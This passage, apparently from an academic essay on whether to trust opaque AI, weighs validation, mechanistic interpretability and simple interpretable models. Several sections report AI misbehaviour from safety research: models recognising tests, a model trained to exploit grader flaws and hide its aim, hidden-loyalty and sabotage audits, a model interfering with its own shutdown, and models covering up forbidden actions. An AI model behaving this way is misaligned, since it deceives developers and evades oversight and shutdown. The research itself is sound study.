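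Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations only move the problem to a second algorithm, the one that produces the explanation. The doctor has no more reason to believe that this algorithm has described the first one correctly than she had to believe the first one. This argument overstates the difficulty a little, because a weighted sum of three symptoms is much easier to check than a network with millions of weights. But she can't tell by reading the sum whether it matches the network.

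Their own view of transparency is unclear. They say that computational reliabilism "does not require transparency", but later add transparency to the list of indicators and call it "necessary, although not sufficient". The rest of their argument makes more sense if they mean that an explanation can be one piece of evidence for reliability among others.

They are clearer that a reliable prediction doesn't settle what to do. Suppose an algorithm detects a raised risk that a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Two doctors both want to be safe, but one gives antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both believe the algorithm, and they could still disagree even if someone fully explained its prediction.

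A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening provides evidence about outcomes that doesn't depend on explanation. Researchers randomly divided about 106,000 women into two groups. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other, an AI system marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the group with AI and 73.8% in the group without it, with no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

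This is strong evidence for using the system in Swedish screening, whether or not anyone knows how it arrived at its scores, and it's hard to see what an explanation of those scores would have added. But the evidence is about the radiologists and the system working together, and a radiologist can't use it to determine whether a particular mark is a tumour. Finding more cancers at screening also doesn't prove that fewer women will die, since some of the extra cancers may grow too slowly to do harm.

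### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Grote (2023) argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that results from drug trials carry over to new patients much better than measurements of a model's performance do. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, but the images a network receives change when a hospital buys different cameras. The network's accuracy can also suffer when the patients or the labelling practices differ. Grote cites a study of networks that seemed to detect Covid-19 accurately in chest X-rays, many of which relied on features such as text markers, the edges of the image and the position of the patient's shoulders.

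Drug trials have a milder form of this problem, because the patients in a trial often differ from the patients doctors treat afterwards. One good trial may still be enough to justify prescribing a drug in another country, but it would be rash to assume that one good test is enough to justify using a network in a new setting.

Holm's objection is about patients. In an example from Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer, recommends removing both breasts and lists the likely side effects. She will want to know why it ranked this above a less drastic operation, but her doctor can only say that the system is usually right. Holm accepts that the doctor may have good reason to believe the recommendation, and even that validation may be enough for some medical decisions. But Holm thinks that when doctor and patient are supposed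 to decide together, the patient is owed the reasoning too.

Durán and Jongsma would answer that the doctor has to explain the treatments, not the algorithm. They want such systems to rank several options and give the risks of each, so that patients can choose by their own values. This seems right, since a patient who learns how women like her have fared after each operation can make an informed choice without knowing anything about the network. But a bare recommendation doesn't give her that information, and neither does a high overall accuracy.

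### Rare but serious errors

A system can be right nearly every time and still make a mistake so bad that people should stop believing it. Humphreys raised this objection to reliabilism in 2020, calling it "statistically insignificant but serious errors". Durán illustrates it with the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after its launch in 1996. Part of its navigation software came from the Ariane 4, where it had always worked, so by its record it was reliable. On the Ariane 5, the software tried to store a number for the rocket's horizontal velocity that was larger than 32,767, the most its format could hold.

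Durán accepts that this problem is real and replied in 2025 with rules for revising one's beliefs after such an error. Under these rules, if conditions have changed, people should suspend their belief that the system is reliable rather than abandon that belief. A face recognition system that fails on people in surgical masks may still be reliable on unmasked faces. If the system's reputation rested on the wrong kind of evidence, as with the criminal-face classifier, people should adopt a better indicator of reliability once they have one, even if it shows that the system is unreliable.

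In other cases the relevant check was missing. NarxCare, which American doctors use to assess whether patients are misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman called Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Durán responds by giving more weight to social scrutiny, so that experts who examine a case like Kathryn's can overrule the output and decide whether the system is still reliable for other patients.

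Durán also proposes recognising bad luck by running the algorithm at least twice under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is probably systematic; otherwise it may have been a random fault that shouldn't count against the system. This would work for a passing hardware fault. But a trained classifier normally gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, so almost every mistake it made would count as systematic, including the occasional mistakes that reliabilism is meant to allow.

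All of these rules concern what people should think after something has gone wrong. To protect anyone beforehand, a reliabilist would have to count serious errors separately and require them to be extremely rare, which takes many test cases to confirm. If a system makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 cases, a test of 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of including none.

Durán replies that algorithms will always make errors, and that Humphreys seems to expect more certainty than any theory of justification could provide. That is true, and explanations wouldn't provide certainty either. But the Ariane case still counts against relying on track records alone. An engineer who noticed the size limit in the code would have had a reason to worry, and no number of successful Ariane 4 flights could have given her that reason.

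### Which cases should count

Durán's definition of reliability refers to an "appropriate range of cases" but doesn't specify what makes a range appropriate, so the generality problem remains. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman, whom Durán quotes, argues that reliabilists need a method for choosing the range.

One of Durán's own examples shows how much depends on the choice. Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, had some success in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to what local doctors thought best. Agreement with doctors is an imperfect measure, because they might have been wrong, but Durán reasonably concludes that a system may be reliable in one place and not in another.

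This becomes a problem when people choose the range after seeing the results. Durán says that BenevolentAI seems to remain reliable for all cases except patients with weak immune systems. That may be a sensible description of baricitinib, but as a general method it would let any system count as reliable, because anyone could leave out the cases it got wrong. The pneumonia network, for example, would count as reliable if we excluded Indiana and any other place where it failed.

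The obvious remedy is to set the range before testing, based on where people intend to use the system. A hospital can do this for its own patients, but it is much harder for a company that wants to sell the same network to a thousand hospitals, which differ in their scanners, patients, staff and the tokens they put in the corner of an X-ray. The company can't test every combination, so it has to judge which differences could affect the output. Someone who knew what the network responds to could judge this far better.

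### Reasons that the user can hold

Even a well-chosen test may measure the wrong thing if it leaves out the person who reads the output. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, point out that reliabilism is about how people form beliefs, which depends on the user as well as the machine. In their main example, a rescue robot for police and emergency crews might label an object on its screen "door, 100%". A newcomer could conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the robot's limits would be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another.

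The robot also draws a map of radiation, which its designers built to show radiation from solid objects. An officer in a contaminated laboratory might see no radiation on the map and walk into danger that could be fatal. Testing the map's accuracy on solid objects would not reveal this problem. To rely on the map properly, the officer needs to know what it leaves out, which requires only a modest understanding of the map but more than its success rate.

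Schmidt and Blatt also argue that a process must be right more often to count as reliable when the stakes are higher. In a well-known example they use, you are at your bank on a Friday and remember that it opens on Saturdays, so you decide to come back tomorrow instead of queuing. If the worst that can happen is a small fine, it seems natural to say that you know the bank will be open. If a missed deposit would be disastrous, it seems that you don't know and ought to check, although your evidence is the same.

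Philosophers disagree about whether stakes can affect knowledge. Someone who thinks they can't could say that you know the bank will be open but shouldn't act on it without checking, which is close to Durán and Jongsma's distinction between believing a result and acting on it. On either view, a map of radiation needs a lower error rate than a system for sorting holiday photographs.

Schmidt and Blatt's most important claim is that people who want to act responsibly must be able to give themselves and others reasons for relying on a system. An officer can't appeal to the robot's reliability if she has no evidence of it. Durán and Formanek had already required researchers to have reasons for trusting their methods, but police officers and most doctors can't assess software validation. Schmidt and Blatt therefore propose certification by independent institutions, which would test the system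 together with its users, check how well those users had been trained, and publish their findings for other experts to scrutinize. The officer could then cite a trustworthy institution's certification as her reason for relying on the robot.

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, propose something similar for the law. They want regulators to make validation a central requirement for opaque systems, with testing before and after release, independent audits, and liability for developers whose systems fail. An explainable system that hasn't passed its tests would remain provisional and unsuitable for high-stakes use. They would still require explanations where useful and where the cost is reasonable. Continued testing could catch a network whose accuracy drops in a new hospital, which addresses one weakness of the comparison with drugs. They acknowledge that it remains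 unclear how far anyone can validate systems that keep changing.

However, Schmidt and Blatt say that developers must give certifiers a "construction model", which lists the system's main parts, how they interact, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. Without it, certifiers would have little idea where errors were likely to come from. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that computational reliabilism cannot avoid the demand for transparency altogether. For a neural network, even a complete construction model might not be enough. It would describe the pneumonia network's training data and layers, but it would not include the metal token, because nobody designed the network to look for it.

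## The case for knowing a model's internal mechanisms

Finding out whether the pneumonia network uses the metal token requires studying the trained network, because its designers could not have said. Advocates of mechanistic knowledge think trust in capable systems depends on this kind of study. They argue that a track record can't show whether a process is sound or has merely given the same answers as a sound one so far.

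Suppose a small network adds three digits and gets all 1,000 possible sums right. It may add the first two digits and then the third, or the last two and then the first. Testing its answers can't show which method it uses, because both give the same answer for every input. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem as a common motivation for the field, since many algorithms can do the same task and success doesn't reveal which one a network uses. The difference is harmless here because the test covered every case. But the pneumonia network's first test covered only two hospitals, and in Indiana a network that relied on the lungs would have given different answers from one that relied on the tokens.

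Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, imagine an AI system that recommends a stock. Its user could buy because earlier tips made money, but she may want to know what makes the business a good investment, especially if the system could be trying to mislead her. They add that a system has too many possible inputs to list. Any description of its behaviour must therefore omit some or group them together, which makes it a poor guide to unfamiliar cases. A reliabilist can reply that doctors prescribed aspirin with similarly incomplete knowledge of its effects, but an AI system, unlike aspirin, might behave differently when it is being tested.

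Some AI systems can recognise when they are being tested. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's work at Google DeepMind, describes what happened when the company Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model (a network that generates text). The tests found no misbehaviour, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers compared its internal activity on a prompt about being in a test with its activity on a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. The model then seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, so the researchers could measure its behaviour again. Running more of the original tests would only have added misleading results. But looking inside the model helped here by repairing the test, which a reliabilist could also welcome.

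Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar argument about "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Developers can discover that a jailbreak exists only by finding a prompt that works. He hopes that if they could look inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

### Four marks of a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by the explanations it seeks, which must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

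A *model-level* explanation describes only the network, not the product around it, which may include search tools, hidden instructions or several networks working together. This limits what the explanation can justify, since people usually rely on the whole product. An *ontic* explanation refers only to things that exist. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" is not ontic, because there is no aether. A *causal-mechanistic* explanation gives every step from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to something real but leaves out the steps. An explanation is *falsifiable* if some experiment could show it is wrong.

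"The network flagged this X-ray because of the token" is only the start of a mechanistic explanation, because it leaves out the steps inside the network. LIME's weighted sums aren't mechanistic explanations either, because LIME fits them to the network's outputs and nothing inside the network has to correspond to them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. They call it explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's, layer by layer, over a stated set of inputs. Both ways of adding three digits are behaviourally faithful to the small network, but at most one describes the network's steps.

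This assumes that there is one correct account of what the steps are. Williams and colleagues doubt it. Biologists can study an animal as organs, cells or molecules, and none of these is the one correct way to divide it. They think the best way to divide a network likewise depends on the researcher's goal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that a good explanation depends on its purpose and the precision it needs, but they still think there is a definite structure to find. This disagreement may matter less than it seems for deciding whether to trust a system, because the doctor only needs a description detailed enough to distinguish reading lungs from reading tokens.

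### Finding features and changing them

As a network processes an input, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to something recognisable, such as a token in the corner of an X-ray. A single neuron, the unit that produces one activation, can respond to unrelated things, though researchers once hoped each neuron would stand for only one. For example, a neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

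One common tool for separating such mixtures is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations from a large stock of patterns while using only a few at a time. In a simple version, training minimises

|x − Σ fᵢdᵢ|² + λ Σ |fᵢ|.

Here x is the list of activations, each dᵢ is a pattern, and fᵢ is the strength of that pattern on the current input. The first term measures the error in rebuilding the activations from the patterns. The second penalises using many patterns, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers then look at the inputs on which a pattern is strongest and guess what it represents. The method assumes that features are rare and add together, so it may misdescribe features that are common or combine in other ways.

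Even a correct guess doesn't show that the network uses the feature, which was the problem with Bouaziz and Chebouba's X-ray classifier. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that activations represent a feature. The activations must carry information about the feature. The network must use that information, so that removing it worsens performance. Researchers must also be able to cause a predictable mistake by inserting the information where it doesn't belong.

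Activation patching can test the last condition. Researchers run the network on one input and save some of its activations. They then run it on a second input, replacing the corresponding activations with the saved ones. If copying the "token" activations from a Mount Sinai X-ray into a run on an Indiana X-ray raises the pneumonia score, those activations help cause the score. If the score stays the same, they probably don't, unless another part of the network compensates for the replacement.

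Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the drop to features for detecting harm and refusing requests, which together directed the model's attention away from the correct answer. Turning down a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. Anthropic presents this work as preliminary, but changing the feature gives much better evidence of its role than observing that it appears whenever the model gets an answer wrong.

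### Testing a proposed algorithm

Patching can show that some activations matter without showing what calculation they belong to. To investigate the calculation, researchers use interchange interventions, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2021. The researchers write down an algorithm the network might be following and match each of its intermediate results to a set of activations. Then they make the same swap in the algorithm and the network and compare the answers.

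Suppose we think the network that adds three digits starts by adding the first two and stores the result in a particular group of neurons. We give it a base input of 1, 2, 3 and a source input of 4, 5, 9. In the algorithm, we replace the base's first result, 1 + 2 = 3, with the source's, 4 + 5 = 9. Adding the base's last digit then gives 12. In the network, we copy the group's activations from the source run into the base run. If the network also answers 12, the trial supports our hypothesis. If the group actually held the sum of the last two digits, the answer would be 1 + 14 = 15, and if the network didn't use the group at all, it would be 6.

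Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the two answers match. Over n pairs of a base b and a source s, it is

(1/n) Σ 1[N(b, s) = A(b, s)],

where N is the network's answer after the swap, A is the algorithm's, and the bracket counts as 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. With made-up results for four trials:

| Base | Source | Algorithm's answer | Network's answer | Match |
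|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 9 | 12 | 12 | Yes |
| 2, 2, 5 | 3, 6, 0 | 14 | 14 | Yes |
| 7, 1, 4 | 0, 2, 8 | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| 5, 3, 9 | 9, 8, 1 | 26 | 17 | No |

The accuracy is 0.75. In the failed trial, the network gave the base's ordinary sum, as if there had been no swap. This was also the only trial in which the source's first two digits added up to more than nine, so the network may store larger sums somewhere else. We would need more trials to find out. But the test has already distinguished the two methods of adding, which checking all 1,000 sums could not do.

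The method also works on larger networks. In 2023 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues applied it to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion weights. They asked the model whether a price fell between two limits, and found that it computed whether the price was above the lower limit and whether it was below the upper one, then combined the two results.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an argument about scientific theories to explain why a high score should count as evidence. It would be a miracle if a badly wrong theory made so many accurate new predictions. Similarly, an explanation that keeps predicting a network's activations at every layer, even after researchers interfere with them, is probably close to the truth. This argument is reasonable as long as no rival algorithm or network with random weights would score equally well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the statistical tests used in practice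 may be much too weak to support the conclusion.

### Attribution graphs

It's easy to propose an algorithm for adding three digits, but much harder to propose one for how a language model answers an arbitrary question. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that produces candidate algorithms in the form of attribution graphs. Researchers first build a replacement model, in which readable features stand in for some of the network's original parts. For a given prompt, they then graph the active features, with arrows showing how much each one contributed to the next and to the answer.

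For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas, then to "Austin". It also included a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers tested the two-step path by replacing the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step and wasn't only recalling a link between two cities.

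Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published were successes. Understanding one graph took a few hours, even for a prompt of tens of words. The graphs don't explain why the model attended to some words and not others, and they include "error" terms for whatever the features failed to capture. Without corrections for those errors, the best replacement for an 18-layer test model matched the original's most likely next word on only half of a varied set of prompts. A graph is therefore a hypothesis until someone tests it with an intervention, as the researchers did for Texas.

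Each graph also covers only one prompt, but a claim about new conditions needs a description that holds across prompts. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the hope of reading a network "the way we read a computer program". One obstacle is that a network can have strong connections between features that never occur together. Someone reading the weights might mistake such a connection for part of the program, although it is useless or even harmful. In August 2026, Turner and colleagues at Anthropic were studying this problem in a single-layer model.

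### Audits of planted flaws

Nobody has a list of the true mechanisms in a large network to check these methods against. Researchers can instead plant a flaw in a model and see whether others can find it.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a language model to seek high scores from the automatic graders used in training, even by exploiting the graders' mistakes. One supposed mistake was a preference for recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal its aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three found it.

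Those three teams had the model's weights and its training data. Some members used sparse autoencoders to find suspicious features, and they also questioned the model and searched the data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed. This suggests that questioning from outside may not be enough, but the fourth team lacked the data as well as the weights, so we can't tell from the audit how much knowledge of the mechanism contributed to the other teams' success. The training data included documents describing the graders' mistakes, which a team with access could find by searching.

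Later audits have been less favourable to internal methods. For AuditBench (2026), Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties, and had an AI agent investigate them. Tools for examining the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that generated varied questions to ask the models. In January 2026, Anthropic also tested whether its pre-release audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company, and reported that they could catch an overt saboteur. A model that hid its intentions would presumably be harder to catch.

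A planted flaw may also be easier to find than an accidental one, because someone added it in a particular round of training. A team that finds the flaw it was looking for hasn't shown that the model has no others.

### From complete understanding to practical use

Some of the field's leading researchers have given up complete understanding as their immediate goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring their progress with experiments.

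One of Nanda's reasons was the Claude Sonnet 4.5 case, where simple subtraction worked without any contribution from years of research into complete explanations. Another was his team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which they studied for most of 2024. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model, but linear probes did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, and it can detect a concept without explaining how the model uses it.

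In a companion post, Google DeepMind's researchers call interpretability "weak at being complete or precise" and suggest using it to investigate single incidents, for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". For example, if a model inserts a security flaw into important code, they want to know whether it was scheming or confused. In one of their early cases, a model interfered with its own shutdown. It stopped interfering when they told it clearly that being shut down took priority over finishing its task, which suggests that it had been confused about its instructions. They learned this by changing the prompt, without tracing any circuits. Williams and colleagues argue more generally that careful experiments on behaviour are also evidence about mechanisms.

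This retreat is a problem for the view that mechanistic knowledge should justify trust. Researchers can justify distrust by finding one bad mechanism, even with a partial search. To justify trust by studying mechanisms, they would have to show that no bad mechanism exists, which takes something close to the complete understanding they no longer expect soon. In the pneumonia network, finding a circuit that detects cloudy lungs would be reassuring, but it wouldn't rule out another that detects the token.

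A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that hardly anyone can foresee the uses of the most important breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin could not have planned their work around its applications, especially not applications within ten years. That is a good reason to keep funding ambitious research, but it doesn't help anyone who has to decide now whether to rely on a system.

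Cammarata takes a more optimistic view of the evidence in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, arguing that researchers misread the early examples of tangled neurons. In 2023 a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a more recent model, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job in each direction of their activity, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. If that holds up, researchers could study networks directly, without first translating them into the features of a second model. But the estimates are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but points out that outsiders can't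 tell whether it applies to leading companies' models with undisclosed designs. Even a complete list of what each neuron responds to would not explain how the neurons work together.

Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities in a similar way to DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team's main goal had been "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks, and that it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's output may miss more. Another is that Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Both reasons make it more urgent to understand a model's mechanisms,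 even though the team is putting less effort into understanding them fully.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026) ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They hope so, because tests of behaviour can miss a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. But they say it isn't clear that current mechanistic methods can catch such failures either. They also warn that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence, and they want to combine evidence from inside a model with evidence from its behaviour.

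### Whether people could understand the mechanisms

Better methods might not be enough, because a network could use concepts that no person can grasp, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call "alien concepts". Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that such concepts don't matter much. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a broad class of intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. In its weak form, they can understand most of the important behaviour.

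Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they offer no argument that either form of the conjecture is true, and they haven't yet defined the class of systems precisely. They argue that the field needs at least the weak form to be true, since researchers could hardly explain networks whose concepts were mostly beyond them. The successes so far, such as identifying the states and capitals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, give the conjecture only limited support, because people most easily recognise mechanisms that use concepts they already have.

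Even the weak form may not be enough for trust. An engineer who understood 95% of what a network does could repair many faults and explain many incidents. But she couldn't say the network would behave acceptably in a new situation if the other 5% might determine its behavior there.

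## The case against explaining opaque models after the fact

If nobody can understand every part of a large network, one answer is to use a model small enough to understand completely. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends this for decisions about bail, parole, credit and medical treatment. She thinks explaining opaque models after training helps keep bad models in use. The position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that XAI has faulty foundations and that researchers should move beyond it.

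### Why a simpler explanation is wrong somewhere

Rudin's main argument is that an explanation simpler than an opaque model must be wrong for some inputs. If it matched the model perfectly, it would be the same model, and people could use the explanation and throw the original away. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. She concludes that people can't trust such explanations, and so can't trust the model either.

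The last step goes too far, because a model with an excellent record may be worth relying on even if its explanations are poor. But someone who receives a single explanation usually can't tell whether it is among the tenth that are wrong, which is a real problem for a defendant or a patient.

An explanation can also match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model reached them. COMPAS is a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS's scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data. A second model could therefore predict the scores partly from race even if COMPAS never used it.

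Heatmaps have a different weakness. They show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. In Rudin's example, the heatmap explaining why a photograph of a husky might be labelled "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the first might think the network had recognised the dog for good reasons.

### Simple models that match opaque ones

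Rudin's alternative to COMPAS predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, the rule's rates of correct and mistaken predictions were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list f that minimises

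(1/n) Σ 1[f is wrong about person i] + λ × size(f).

The first term is the share of the n people in the training data whom the list misclassifies, and size(f) is the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if that reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but CORELS solved this case in under a minute.

A short list has practical advantages too. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of a typo, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one. A judge who reads the three rules can also see that they don't account for how serious the current crime is. COMPAS doesn't either, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

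However, matching COMPAS doesn't show that simple rules can match a neural network. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is opaque because it is secret. Rudin says it would probably be interpretable if its owners published it. She has better evidence from a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO told entrants to build an opaque model of who would default and then explain it. Interpretable models did just as well on the data, and a team that included Rudin won a prize with one. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data, and their most accurate final models were simple.

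Rudin offers a reason to expect the same result elsewhere. A limited dataset often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and she calls this group of models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one simple model. This is a conjecture, and it provides no method for finding the simple model, but it fits the results on credit and arrests.

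Those results all come from tables of meaningful features, such as age and number of past crimes. Rudin accepts that deep networks do much better on images and sound. For images she proposes a network with an extra layer that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training photographs. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from. But the comparison layer takes its input from an ordinary deep network, so a person can see which parts were matched but not what made the network score them as similar.

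The claim that an interpretable model can do as well as an opaque one currently has no support for language models. Rudin gave no evidence about them, and Fleisher, who defends post-hoc explanation in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), notes that opaque networks seem to have an advantage in tasks such as translation. The leading language models are all huge neural networks, and nobody has built a model that a person could follow from start to finish and that writes or programs nearly as well.

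Rudin's advice still matters for deciding when to use a language model. She suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no organisation may use an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. This would allow language models for translation, but before using one to predict defaults, a bank would have to check whether a short scoring rule predicts them as well.

### Faithful explanations and understandable ones

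Afroogh and colleagues criticize explanations meant to make users trust complex models, though they accept that the same methods can help developers find faults. They first argue that these explanations face a "deep-superficial paradox". An explanation that follows a network's real calculation is too complicated for most users. A simple one, such as a bar chart of the most important features, leaves out or distorts so much that users only think they understand.

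In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) describe the same tension as a trade-off. They point out that a complete explanation would have to include the training data as well as the model, which would usually be more than a person could understand, even for an interpretable model. For example, reading the three rules about arrests doesn't reveal why the Florida data produced them.

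"Trade-off" is the better word because an explanation may be both faithful and simple enough for a particular purpose, as LIME's was for the students who noticed that the classifier relied on snow.

### The model and the world

Even a perfectly readable model doesn't explain the thing it predicts. Rudin says of models that predict arrests that the importance of a variable in the model doesn't show that it causes crime. Afroogh and colleagues think people constantly make this mistake with XAI, and they distinguish four cases:

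| | Explaining the model | Explaining the world |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | Correctly identifies a cause inside the model | Correctly identifies a cause inside the model, but wrongly implies that it is a cause in the world |
| Correlations | Wrongly presents a correlation inside the model as a cause | Presents a correlation inside the model as an explanation of something in the world |

Suppose the pneumonia network gives higher scores to X-rays from portable scanners. The type of scanner may raise the score, but it would be absurd to conclude that portable scanners give people pneumonia. If the network is responding to something that often goes with portable scanners, such as the patient's posture, then the claim that the scanner raises the score is also wrong. Someone who used that claim to explain why people get pneumonia would be wrong about both the network and the disease.

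Nobody would blame a scanner for pneumonia, but other cases are easier to get wrong. Afroogh and colleagues describe a loan model that uses age only to correct its other features. Let d be an applicant's true risk of default and a be an effect of age that has nothing to do with d. If the bank's measure of debt is d + a, a model can recover the risk exactly by computing

(d + a) − a = d.

A faithful explanation would show that age affects the model's predictions as much as debt does, even though age doesn't predict default at all in this example.

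*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that better methods can't remove this gap. Reliability tests compare a model's outputs with what happens, and faithfulness tests compare an explanation with the model, but neither compares how the model works with how the world works. A perfectly faithful account of Ptolemy's astronomy would describe his calculations, not how the planets move. Mechanistic interpretability has the same limit, because even a detailed account of a network's circuits describes only the network.

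This is compatible with Oh's earlier defence of post-hoc explanation, because Oh and Jin still think explanations can suggest hypotheses for scientists to test, as in the diabetes study.

This charge is correct, but it doesn't count against every use of explanations. A doctor who asks whether the network is using the metal token is asking about the model. Afroogh and colleagues reply that companies sell XAI to doctors and other professionals for real decisions, and that words such as "reason" and "decision factor" lead people to read explanations as facts about the world. In their example, radiologists must decide whether to biopsy a breast lesion. A good heatmap highlights the lesion, which the radiologists have already found, but doesn't show whether it is dangerous.

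Afroogh and colleagues sometimes blur the distinction themselves. They describe a study in which the language model BERT assigned protocols for brain scans. Heatmaps marked the words that mattered most to the model, and removing those words made it much less accurate. But experts found that the marked words often missed what was clinically decisive. Afroogh and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps frequently misrepresented the model's reasoning. The removal test suggests instead that the heatmaps were at least partly right about the model and that the model was relying on the wrong words, which a hospital would want to know.

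### Does an explanation need another explanation?

Afroogh and colleagues also try to show by logic alone that post-hoc explanation defeats itself. Call the opaque model M₁ and the second model that explains it M₂, and let

P = {M₂ | M₂ does not completely and faithfully match M₁}.

M₂ is complete if it represents every part of M₁'s calculation in enough detail, and faithful if its internal process is about the same as M₁'s.

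Suppose M₂ is not in P. Then M₂ makes M₁ understandable, so M₁ is no longer opaque and didn't need a second model. Now suppose M₂ is in P. Then the relation between M₂ and M₁ is still opaque, and a third model, M₃, has to explain it. If M₃ is complete, all the models become understandable and the whole arrangement is unnecessary. If it isn't, it needs M₄, and so on forever. In symbols:

(M₂ ∈ P → self-elimination ∨ infinite regress) ∧ (M₂ ∉ P → self-elimination).

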